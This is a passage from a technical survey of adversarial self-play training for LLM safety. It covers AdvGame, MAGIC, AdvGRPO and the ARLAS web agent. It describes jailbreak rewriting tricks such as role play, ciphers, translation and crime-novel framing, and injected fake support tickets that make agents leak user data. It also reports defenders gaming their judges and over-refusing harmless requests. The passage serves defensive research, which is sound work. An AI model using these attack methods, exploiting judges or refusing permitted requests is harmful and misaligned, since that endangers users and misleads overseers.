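Paulus and colleagues object to shared weights partly because the two roles' updates can conflict, which may also make the attacks less varied. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is unsafe as a defender, because a user could give it the same instructions. This second argument doesn't depend on the updates conflicting, so the later finding that the conflict in any one update is tiny doesn't weaken it. However, the AdvGame experiments don't include a version with shared weights, so when AdvGame beats Self-RedTeam, the difference could come from the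 separate weights, the rewards, the judge or the update rule.

AdvGame also shows that if each model could assign any probability to any text, the KL penalty would leave exactly one best strategy for each player, and so exactly one Nash equilibrium. The ideal defender in this derivation knows the original request and whether it was harmful, but a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest.

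### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A language model that scores answers one at a time may give a 6 to one answer and an 8 to an equally good one on another topic. Paulus and colleagues expected it to be more reliable at choosing the better of two answers, so they built the training step around such choices:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the original request.
2. A judge checks whether each version keeps the request's meaning. A version that keeps it automatically beats one that doesn't.
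3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version.
4. The judge reads the two answers side by side and picks the better one, by compliance for a harmless request and by deflection for a harmful one.
5. The judge compares the winning answers to the two versions, using the opposite criterion, to decide which version was the better attack.

Because step 5 uses only winning answers, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one.

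Each comparison produces a winner, w, and a loser, l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such pairs by minimising

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the current model's probability of producing the text, π₀ is the reference model's, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The square bracket measures how much more training has raised the winner than the loser. It is zero at the start and grows as the model learns the preference. The push on each pair is proportional to one minus the σ term. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the bracket reaches 20, so pairs that the model has already learned have little further effect.

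DPO can also train a model on text that a slightly different model wrote. AdvGame uses this to generate the attacks and answers with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so neither model has to react to every sudden change in the other.

Paulus and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
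|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Latest model writes the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

The averaged model and the paired comparisons mattered more than the learning attacker. With an attacker that never learned to win, the defender still got 87% of AdvGame's improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench. The attacker's learning helped, but a defender can apparently gain a lot from training on rewritten prompts even if the attacker rewriting them doesn't improve.

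Training curves can mislead. The run with single scores had higher validation rewards than the standard run, but its defender was less safe on every test. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. The two runs used different judges for validation, so their curves were not strictly comparable, but a smaller judge with seven billion parameters also gave higher rewards than the usual one with 32 billion.

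The GRPO version had large swings in reward, and the defender's validation reward declined. Averaging raised the attack success rate on DAN to 63.7%, well above the original model's. GRPO depends on rollouts from the current model, so averaging, which helped DPO, may have given it outdated data. On Llama 3.1, only 1.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded against the GRPO version, but the defender answered only 45.6% of the harmless ones, down from 98.8% before training. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might make GRPO work.

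Standard AdvGame also over-refused on Llama, where it answered 69.9% of those harmless prompts, compared with 94.4% on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues blame the weaker Llama attacker, which they think wrote too few convincing examples of harmless requests that look dangerous.

Each run used 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, half to generate text and half to train, for at most 48 hours or 1,000 steps, or no more than 768 GPU-hours. With a batch of 32 requests, each step produces up to 64 attacks and 128 answers, and the judge assesses them all.

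### MAGIC: preparing the attacker, then taking turns

MAGIC keeps GRPO and an almost zero-sum reward, but trains the attacker before the game starts. Xiaoyu Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they used supervised fine-tuning to prepare the attacker on SorryBench, a collection of 440 harmful requests that each come in 20 rewritten forms, including slang, role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations.

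SorryBench contains harmful requests and their rewritten forms, but not the reasoning that connects them. Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write that reasoning as a first-person monologue, working out what would reveal that a request is harmful and how to hide it. They then trained the attacker on these examples and on 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look suspicious.

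The game itself uses 30,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. The two models take turns:

1. Training freezes the attacker for 15 steps. The attacker writes one attack for each request, the defender writes four answers to it, and GRPO compares the four answers.
2. Training freezes the defender for 15 steps. The attacker writes four attacks for each request, the defender answers each one once, and GRPO compares the four attacks.

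Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, is the judge. The defender gains one point for a safe answer and loses one for an unsafe answer. It also gains half a point if it correctly chooses whether to refuse, and loses half a point if it doesn't. The attacker receives the opposite score, plus half a point if it follows the format or minus half a point if it doesn't. Each update uses 256 rollouts from a batch of 64 requests. Wen and colleagues used four GPUs for each role and stopped after 200 of the planned 300 steps.

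GRPO compares attacks within groups of four. If one attack in ten succeeds, all four fail 66% of the time, which leaves no success to compare with the failures. An attacker that has already learned 20 ways to rewrite a request should succeed more often from the start, so more groups should include a success.

However, the warm-up and the learning attacker did not lower attack success when Wen and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives, in percent, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, the share of harmless prompts the model answered in two test sets, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate for chat quality. XSTest consists of harmless requests with alarming words, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

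| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak harmless | XSTest harmless | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Prepared attacker, frozen throughout | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker without preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Both reduced versions resisted more attacks than full MAGIC, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. According to Wen and colleagues, this is likely because a skilled attacker keeps writing harmless prompts that look dangerous, so a defender that refuses anything suspicious keeps losing points. A version trained only on plain requests, with no attacker, answered almost every harmless request in XSTest but only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts written to resemble jailbreaks.

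Training the attacker lowered attack success in AdvGame. In MAGIC, it reduced over-refusal but also somewhat reduced resistance to attacks. The experiments differed in that MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned to attack, while AdvGame's had not. Both suggest that a fixed source of disguised prompts can produce much of the resistance.

Wen and colleagues also found that the attacker learned to combine tricks that SorryBench contains only separately, such as playing a conspiracy theorist and translating the request into French. With one rewrite per request, it succeeded 58% of the time against the original Qwen model, compared with 37% for an untrained attacker. The defender trained alongside it resisted both attackers, with the trained one succeeding 9% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%.

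### AdvGRPO: why joint training is hard for GRPO

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GRPO could train both players despite AdvGame's results. They found that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. Nearly every attack then fails, so most groups provide little or no learning signal.

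Their system, AdvGRPO, uses graded rewards instead of a simple win or loss, so that two failed attacks can still receive different scores. GPT-4.1 is the judge. To score an attack, it rates the defender's answer from 0 to 10 on how well it fulfils the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

An answer with ratings of 8, 6 and 9 gives the attacker a reward of 0.6. A refusal has a = 0, so the attacker gets nothing, whatever the other ratings are. On harmful requests, the defender receives 1 − A, so a flat refusal gets the full reward, unlike in AdvGame. On harmless requests, the defender receives a separate helpfulness reward for relevance and detail.

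The attacker gets a second reward for writing a coherent prompt that stays faithful to the harmful request and follows the chosen strategy. This lets GPT-4.1 distinguish promising failed attacks from bad ones. Attackers that write out their reasoning get a third reward for keeping it concise and committed to the attack. Simple programs block some obvious ways to cheat. For example, the defender gets no reward if it answers an English request in a non-Latin script, because the switch might fool the judge.

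### How adding rewards can hide one of them

When GRPO is used with several rewards, they are usually added up and the advantage is calculated from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows that this can discard information. Suppose four attacks on the same request receive the scores below, and the prompt reward has half the weight of the attack reward, as in AdvGRPO.

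| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.06 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.94 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.06 | −1.34 |

Attacks 1 and 2 were equally successful, but attack 1 had a better prompt. If we add the rewards first, their advantages differ by only 0.12 because attack rewards vary much more than prompt rewards, so the model learns almost nothing about writing better prompts.

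Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) reverses the order by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. In the example, every attack reward and every prompt reward becomes +1 or −1. The weighted sums are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which GDPO then normalises over the whole batch. The last column shows the results if these four attacks are the whole batch. The gap between attacks 1 and 2 is now 0.89.

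Because GDPO scales every reward to the same spread, it can give too much weight to trivial differences. In the example, a difference of 0.1 in the prompt reward now counts half as much as a difference of 0.8 in the attack reward, even if the 0.1 difference is only noise from the judge.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, includes a proof that GRPO cannot distinguish two rollouts with the same total reward, while normalising each reward separately usually can. In an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out.

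In experiments on tool calling, mathematics and programming, Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results with GDPO than with GRPO, including up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. They also found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model may optimize for the easier one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. To address this, they give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. The self-play system CoDeL also uses GDPO.

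Other results are less favourable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, lists four runs that normalised rewards separately. None beat a single reward that counted secondary goals only when the answer was correct. The paper attributes two of the results to the extra rewards diluting the main one. Another run crashed or was unstable, and another ran out of memory, so not all of this is evidence against GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correction for correlated rewards that can be combined with GDPO, but does not claim that the correction always improves results.

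In AdvGRPO, separate normalisation matters mainly for the attacker. The defender's two rewards never occur in the same group, because each request is either harmful or harmless. GRPO would already normalise them separately, so GDPO adds only the final step over the batch.

### A curriculum for the attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker in stages to stop the defender from dominating. The attacker starts with single-message attacks against a frozen GPT-4.1. It can then move on to conversations, where it sees each reply before writing its next message. Each message gets its own reward, so the attacker can learn which one worked, and the conversation ends early if the attack succeeds. In the last stage, the attacker and defender take turns training for 10 steps each, and half of the requests the defender receives are harmless.

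In the first stages, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests from 33% to 79.5% with single messages, and from 60% to 91% with conversations. The conversational attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had not trained on. An abliterated Llama model, which had its refusals removed, succeeded only about 14% of the time, which suggests that attacking takes skill as well as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

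However, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested defenders that had trained only against single-message attacks. The experiments show that the full curriculum produces strong attackers, but they don't show that training against conversational attackers makes defenders safer.

Joint training used groups of eight rollouts, an effective batch size of 4 and two updates per batch. It ran for up to 500 steps on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. This is far less hardware than the 16 H200s used for AdvGame, although every rollout also needed calls to GPT-4.1 for scoring.

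### Results on the same defender

All three teams have trained a defender from Qwen2.5-7B, but each scored its tests differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from the AdvGame paper, which used GPT-4o as the judge, and scored their own models with each benchmark's recommended classifier. The scoring method matters because the untrained model answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests in their tests and 82.4% in AdvGame's. The table gives each result beside the untrained model's score in the same study. The Self-RedTeam row comes from the AdvGame paper. The first four columns show attack success rates and the last two show the share of harmless requests answered, all as percentages.

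| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak harmless | XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 38.6 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 98.4 | 82.4 → 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
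| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 23.7 → 2.0 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

AdvGame clearly outperforms AdvGRPO on WildJailbreak and DAN. On HarmBench, AdvGame and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker both end at 4.7%, but AdvGame started from a higher rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's defenders answer more of XSTest's harmless requests than AdvGame's does. The difference disappears after accounting for starting scores, since AdvGame lost 1.2 points and AdvGRPO lost 0 or 2. MAGIC has the lowest rate on DAN and little over-refusal, but its judge, Qwen3Guard, was also its reward model in training. Its results could therefore look better than they should if the defender learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

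AdvGRPO's defender resisted more attacks on all four tests when it was trained against a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. But the defender also answered fewer harmless requests, down from 95.6% to 88.8% on WildJailbreak, so some of the gain may come from refusing more often. Each figure comes from a single training run.

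AdvGRPO's weak result on DAN may be due to mode collapse. Its attacker came to present almost every harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's word choices more random. One made little difference. The other produced somewhat more varied framings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the strategies remained much the same and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suspect that a defender trained on so few kinds of attack does poorly against DAN's very different prompts. MAGIC's low rate on DAN after a warm-up with 20 kinds of rewriting would fit this explanation. But MAGIC's rate was even lower without the warm-up, at 1.0%, so variety cannot be the only factor.

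### Removing AdvGRPO's parts one at a time

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated joint training with one part missing, running each version for 300 steps with each of three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate (in percent) over the three runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
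| Rewards added before normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The full version has the lowest average on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN, and ties on WildGuardTest, but the differences are small given that there were only three runs. Without GDPO, the average on WildJailbreak is 8.6 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance could easily explain it. The clearest sign of a benefit is that the full version's results are more consistent. Without GDPO or the attacker's early training, the spread on WildJailbreak is about three times as large, which means some runs produced a much weaker defender than others. Longer turns had no clear effect.

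None of these versions became unstable, and all answered about 96% of XSTest's harmless requests. GRPO can therefore train both players, contrary to what the AdvGame experiments suggested. But Bullwinkel and colleagues never removed all the parts at once, and they also used a different judge and graded rewards, so it's unclear which of these changes prevented the instability that Paulus and colleagues saw.

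### Unseen prompts and adaptive attacks

Like the tests of Self-RedTeam, these tests all use chat models without tools. They measure transfer to new attack wordings and, in some cases, new attackers, but not to new environments.

AdvGame and MAGIC trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak, so its disguised test prompts were new in wording but came from the same collection. Neither trained on HarmBench, DAN, WildGuardTest or XSTest. AdvGRPO took its harmful training requests from AdvBench and only harmless ones from WildJailbreak, which may explain part of the gap between it and AdvGame on the WildJailbreak test.

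AdvGame and MAGIC also test the finished defender against automated attacks that adapt to it. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise an attack after each reply. GCG uses the defender's weights to search for a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes it comply. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in percent, on HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

| Attack | AdvGame | MAGIC |
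|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the teams used different settings. Wen and colleagues limited PAIR and TAP to three rounds and GCG to 50 steps, so attacks with more rounds or steps would probably succeed more often. AdvGame's defender resisted readable attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's, which PAIR broke 37.2% of the time, but AdvGame's was no better against GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained it only on natural language, and they suggest using a separate filter for unreadable text.

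AdvGame was also compared with defences that do not train an attacker model. One of these, latent adversarial training, trains a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed. On a Llama model, 5.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defence, compared with 6.4% against AdvGame, and both models answered just under 70% of the harmless prompts. Latent adversarial training stopped every DAN attack, while 42% succeeded against AdvGame. However, AdvGame was more useful, scoring 41.0 on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user questions, compared with 20.7 for the other model. The comparison is not exact, because AdvGame started from Llama 3.1 and the other defence from Llama 3.

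Longer conversations were harder to defend against. Wen and colleagues used X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, and gave it ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only on fixed prompts, although they had their own conversational attacker, which had succeeded against every other model they tried it on.

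## ARLAS: a web agent trained against all earlier attackers

The chat models in AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO only had to answer a prompt. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to web agents. Google's ARLAS system, introduced in the paper in October 2025, was an early use of GRPO to train a tool-using agent and its attacker together. The agent trains against the latest version of the attacker and all earlier ones.

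### One episode

The agent works in BrowserGym, which turns each web page into a plain-text list of its contents, with numbered buttons and fields. BrowserGym's tasks contain no private data, so Wang and colleagues add invented details to the agent's instructions, such as a name, email address and password, and tell the agent to use them only if the task requires them. The attacker tries to make the agent reveal these details.

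An episode has at most five steps, and each step goes like this:

1. The attacker reads the task, the current page and the list of actions open to the agent. It reasons about what might work and then writes an injection.
2. A program inserts the injection at a random line of the page. The attacker's reasoning stays hidden.
3. The agent reads the altered page and makes one tool call, such as clicking a button or filling in a field.
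4. A program searches the call's arguments for the private data. If it finds any, the episode ends. Otherwise the browser carries out the action and the next step begins.

In the paper's example, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco. The attacker adds a notice telling the agent to fill in a hidden field with a technical support report that includes the user's identifiers. It concludes that it must file the report before it can book, and types in the user's name and email address.

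A text search can't be manipulated into a wrong verdict, as a language model judge sometimes can, but it finds only literal copies. If the agent typed the password backwards, the search would miss it, so training doesn't reward the attacker for learning that trick or the agent for resisting it. The search also ignores where the data would go, so an attack can count as successful even if it sends the agent to a field that doesn't exist.

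### Why failure costs both players

Both players receive their reward at the end of the episode.

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails the task or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Both players lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking anything, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. This penalty removes the attacker's incentive to merely confuse the agent, which the AdvGame team worried zero-sum rewards would encourage. It also discourages the agent from giving up whenever a page looks suspicious, since that scores as badly as leaking.

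The drawback is that the agent gets the same reward for leaking the data as for failing the task. Its average reward is twice its task success rate minus one, whatever its leak rate. The agent therefore learns to protect the data only because a leak ends the episode before it can finish the task. When it has no chance of finishing, protecting the data doesn't increase its reward.

### The imitation warm-up

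The base models were poor at both roles, which is a problem for GRPO. ARLAS compares episodes in groups of 16, all on the same task. If an attacker wins 1% of its episodes, 85% of the groups will contain no successes and provide no training signal for GRPO. At a 10% success rate, 19% of the groups will contain no successes.

Wang and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They had larger models from the same two families, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, play both attacker and agent in 10,000 episodes, each on a different task. They kept the episodes in which either side achieved its goal, and fine-tuned the smaller models to copy the successful side. MAGIC's warm-up prepared only the attacker, but this one also trained the agent, because a web agent needs to learn how to operate a page.

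Some BrowserGym tasks were impossible because the text version of the page left out information the agent needed. Reinforcement learning used only tasks that Gemma 3 27B could complete more than 20% of the time. The listed settings are 128 tasks with 16 episodes each, or 2,048 episodes.

### Spreading one reward over several actions

GRPO normalises the final rewards within each group of 16 episodes and applies each episode's resulting advantage to every token of its actions. If the agent completes the task in four episodes, leaks data in six and fails without leaking in the other six, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73, while every leak and every other failure gets −0.58.

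This is a crude way to assign credit. If the agent ignores four injections and obeys the fifth, training penalizes all five actions and rewards the attacker's four failed injections as much as the one that worked. With enough episodes these errors should partly average out, because good actions appear more often in successful episodes. The five-step limit also helps, but an agent that works for a hundred steps would get a much noisier signal.

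ARLAS weights every token in a group equally, instead of averaging within each episode first. This avoids the bias towards long failures that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found in the original GRPO. ARLAS also keeps a KL penalty, measured from the model produced by the imitation stage.

ARLAS discards groups of episodes in which every reward is the same. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ARLAS and similar systems, the attacks change during training but the set of tasks doesn't, so the agent learns nothing more from a task once it always succeeds. An improving attacker can partly make up for this by causing the agent to fail again on a task it had mastered. But if the agent never completes a task, it scores −1 in every episode whether or not there is a leak, so ARLAS discards the whole group and the agent learns nothing about security from that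 task.

### Cyclic learning and the population of attackers

Suppose the attacker uses fake support tickets until the agent learns to ignore them. The attacker then switches to fake messages from the site's administrator, and the agent learns to ignore those too. By then the agent hasn't seen a support ticket for many rounds and may have forgotten how to resist them. The attacker goes back to tickets, and the agent has to learn to ignore them again. Both models keep changing, but the agent never resists both attacks at once. Wang and colleagues call this cyclic learning.

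To prevent it, ARLAS uses population training. It saves the attacker after each round, and for each of the agent's episodes it picks one of the saved attackers at random, with equal odds. An attack that worked in round 2 can therefore still appear in round 15. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of repeating tricks that beat outdated versions. (*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system from OpenAI that does roughly the reverse, training one attacker against many defenders.)

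Picking every attacker with equal odds gives the agent a lot of practice against old attackers but little against the newest and strongest. With one saved attacker per round, the newest one appears in only a fifteenth of the agent's episodes by round 15. Over all 15 rounds, the first attacker supplies about 22% of the agent's practice and the last about 0.4%. The mixture also adds noise to GRPO's comparisons, because an episode can score above the rest of its group just because its attacker was weak.

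Zheng and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't cover ARLAS, because ARLAS averages only over attackers and keeps only the last agent. The support for training against all earlier attackers therefore comes from experiments.

### Results on unseen BrowserGym tasks

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, each with three random seeds. They saved the agent and the attacker at several stages of training, then tested every saved agent against every saved attacker on tasks that were new to the agents. The paper illustrates two of the test tasks, both from MiniWoB, a collection of small artificial web pages for exercises such as choosing an item from a menu.

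The table compares each original model with its final ARLAS agent, both facing the final attacker. The figures are percentages of episodes. Because a leak ends the episode, the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Leaked data (ASR) | Completed the task | Failed without leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 → 37 | 15 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 12 → 17 | 30 → 38 | 58 → 45 |

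For Gemma, leaks fell by 18 points and completed tasks rose by 18, while plain failures stayed level, so the agent became safer without giving up more often. It still leaked data in more than a third of its episodes. When Wang and colleagues tested attackers against agents from the same stage of training, the attack success rate rose as training went on, which suggests that the attacker improved faster than the agent. In AdvGRPO, by contrast, the untrained defender quickly dominated. A web agent may have the harder job, because it has to resist up to five injections and still finish its task.

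The Qwen agent completed more tasks after training but also leaked more often. Its average reward against this attacker still rose from −0.40 to −0.24, so it had improved by the measure used in training. It may have leaked more because an agent that gets better at operating web pages also gets better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern across models, with more capable ones tending to be easier to attack. The Qwen result is also less stable. Task success for the final agent has a standard error of four points, and the agent from the previous stage did slightly better, at 40%.

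### How much the population helps

Wang and colleagues also compared ARLAS with four other ways of training Gemma:

- ARLAS without the population, where the latest agent always meets the latest attacker.
- SPAG, a self-play method first developed for word games. It also pairs the latest players, but it learns from previously collected data.
- Automated red-teaming, in which a frozen model writes injections, a frozen critic suggests how to revise the failures, and only the agent learns.
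- Training on the tasks alone, without attacks.

Every method's agent was tested against every method's attacker. Attacks on the ARLAS agent succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for the version trained without the population of earlier attackers. The ARLAS agent was the safest against every attacker, so it had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained against. The agent trained only on tasks was as easy to attack as the original model.

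Automated red-teaming, which uses a frozen attacker that revises its attempts, did about as well as a version of ARLAS without the population of earlier attackers. Training against a learning attacker was therefore better for the agent only when the agent also kept facing the earlier ones. AdvGame's experiments were consistent with this, since the defender got most of its improvement from an attacker that had learned only the output format.

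A later test found a smaller benefit from training against past opponents. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with and without past opponents and measured how often each agent completed its task without the attack succeeding. The rate was 51.7% with no past opponents, 52.2% when only the defender trained against them, as in ARLAS, and 54.1% when the attacker also trained against past defenders. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated tests of the agent trained without past opponents varied by about one point, so the half-point gain from ARLAS's arrangement could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also used a different set of tasks and PPO instead of GRPO, which may also explain why their result differs from the one in BrowserGym.

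If the population does help, the variety of its attacks is the likely reason. Wang and colleagues converted the attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the average distance between them grew throughout reinforcement learning. However, they pooled the attacks from all the attackers up to each stage. If one attacker wrote only support tickets and the next wrote only administrator's messages, the pool would become more varied even though each attacker had collapsed into a single trick. The measure reflects the variety of attacks the agent practises against, since it trains on the whole pool, but it can't rule out mode collapse in any one attacker.

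### From BrowserGym to AgentDojo

Wang and colleagues then tested their BrowserGym-trained agents on AgentDojo without further training. In AgentDojo, the agent calls simulated tools instead of operating web pages, and the injections are meant to trigger actions such as sending money or posting a phishing link, whereas in training the attacker only tried to obtain private data. The table gives the results in percent.

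| Agent | ASR | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Gemma, ARLAS | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| Gemma, SPAG | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| Gemma, automated red-teaming | 6.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemma, ARLAS without the population | 6.6 | 23.5 |
| Gemma, tasks only | 8.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, original | 1.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, ARLAS | 1.4 | 31.2 |

The improvements are small. On a set of 629 security test cases, the number in AgentDojo's first release, ARLAS would cut successful attacks on Gemma from about 40 to 34, and on Qwen from about 10 to 9.

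Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical for generalisation, because neither automated red-teaming nor ARLAS without the population reduced the attack success rate. But SPAG matched ARLAS without a population, so a population isn't necessary for this result. The comparison doesn't isolate the population's effect, because SPAG also uses a different learning rule.

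The comparison with task-only training is more favourable to ARLAS. Training on web tasks without attacks made Gemma easier to hijack in AgentDojo, raising the hijacking rate from 6.3% to 8.0%. Adding the adversarial game lowered it to 5.4%. For developers who plan to train an agent on web tasks anyway, 8.0% is arguably the right baseline, which makes the gain about three times as large (2.6 percentage points instead of 0.9).

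The bigger problem is that the attacks barely worked on the original models, so there was little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues don't name the AgentDojo attack they used. The benchmark's standard one is a fixed, hand-written "important message" with instructions to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues got it to work nearly 48% of the time on GPT-4o in 2024. They also warn that weak models can have low attack success rates because they fail to complete the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. Gemma completed only about a quarter of its users' tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to low ability.

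Other tests suggest that fixed attacks like this are easy to resist. In *CoDeL* (2026), training a defender on AgentDojo's original attacks cut their success rate from 40% to 4.5% in three rounds. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that holding the standard attack to a low success rate takes little effort. They tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. It blocked every standard attack, but 28% of injections got through when a language model could revise them after seeing which ones succeeded.

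Stronger attacks also work on the Qwen3 family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted TAP, the attack that revises its text after each reply, to AgentDojo. With GPT-5 writing the injections, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3 4B. In the ARLAS test, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the original Qwen3 14B. The models differ in size, and Hofer and colleagues used only 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The low rate in the ARLAS test is probably due more to a weak attack than to the model's robustness.

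The AgentDojo result therefore shows that training in BrowserGym did no harm in a very different environment and may have helped slightly against simple attacks. It does not show how an ARLAS agent would perform there against an attacker that adapts to it. Wang and colleagues could have tested this with their own trained attacker, though it would have needed further training to pursue goals other than stealing private data.

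## CoER and CoDeL: other ways to keep the attacks changing

ARLAS saves every earlier attacker so that the agent keeps facing old attacks. Two systems from September 2026 keep the attacks changing in other ways. CoER, from South China University of Technology, keeps a small pool of past players for both roles and then has the agent imitate stronger models. CoDeL, from Beihang University, uses a language model with fixed weights to search for attacks that still work on the current agent.

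### CoER's pools of past players

Zhang and colleagues use Qwen3.5-9B as both the attacker and the agent. The agent works in seven simulated domains, four from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks such as shopping. The attacker can insert text at several points in the same task. It sees the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, so it can change its approach if the agent ignores the first injection. When Zhang and colleagues withheld this feedback from a trained attacker, its success rate against the original model fell from 38.8% to 29.6%.

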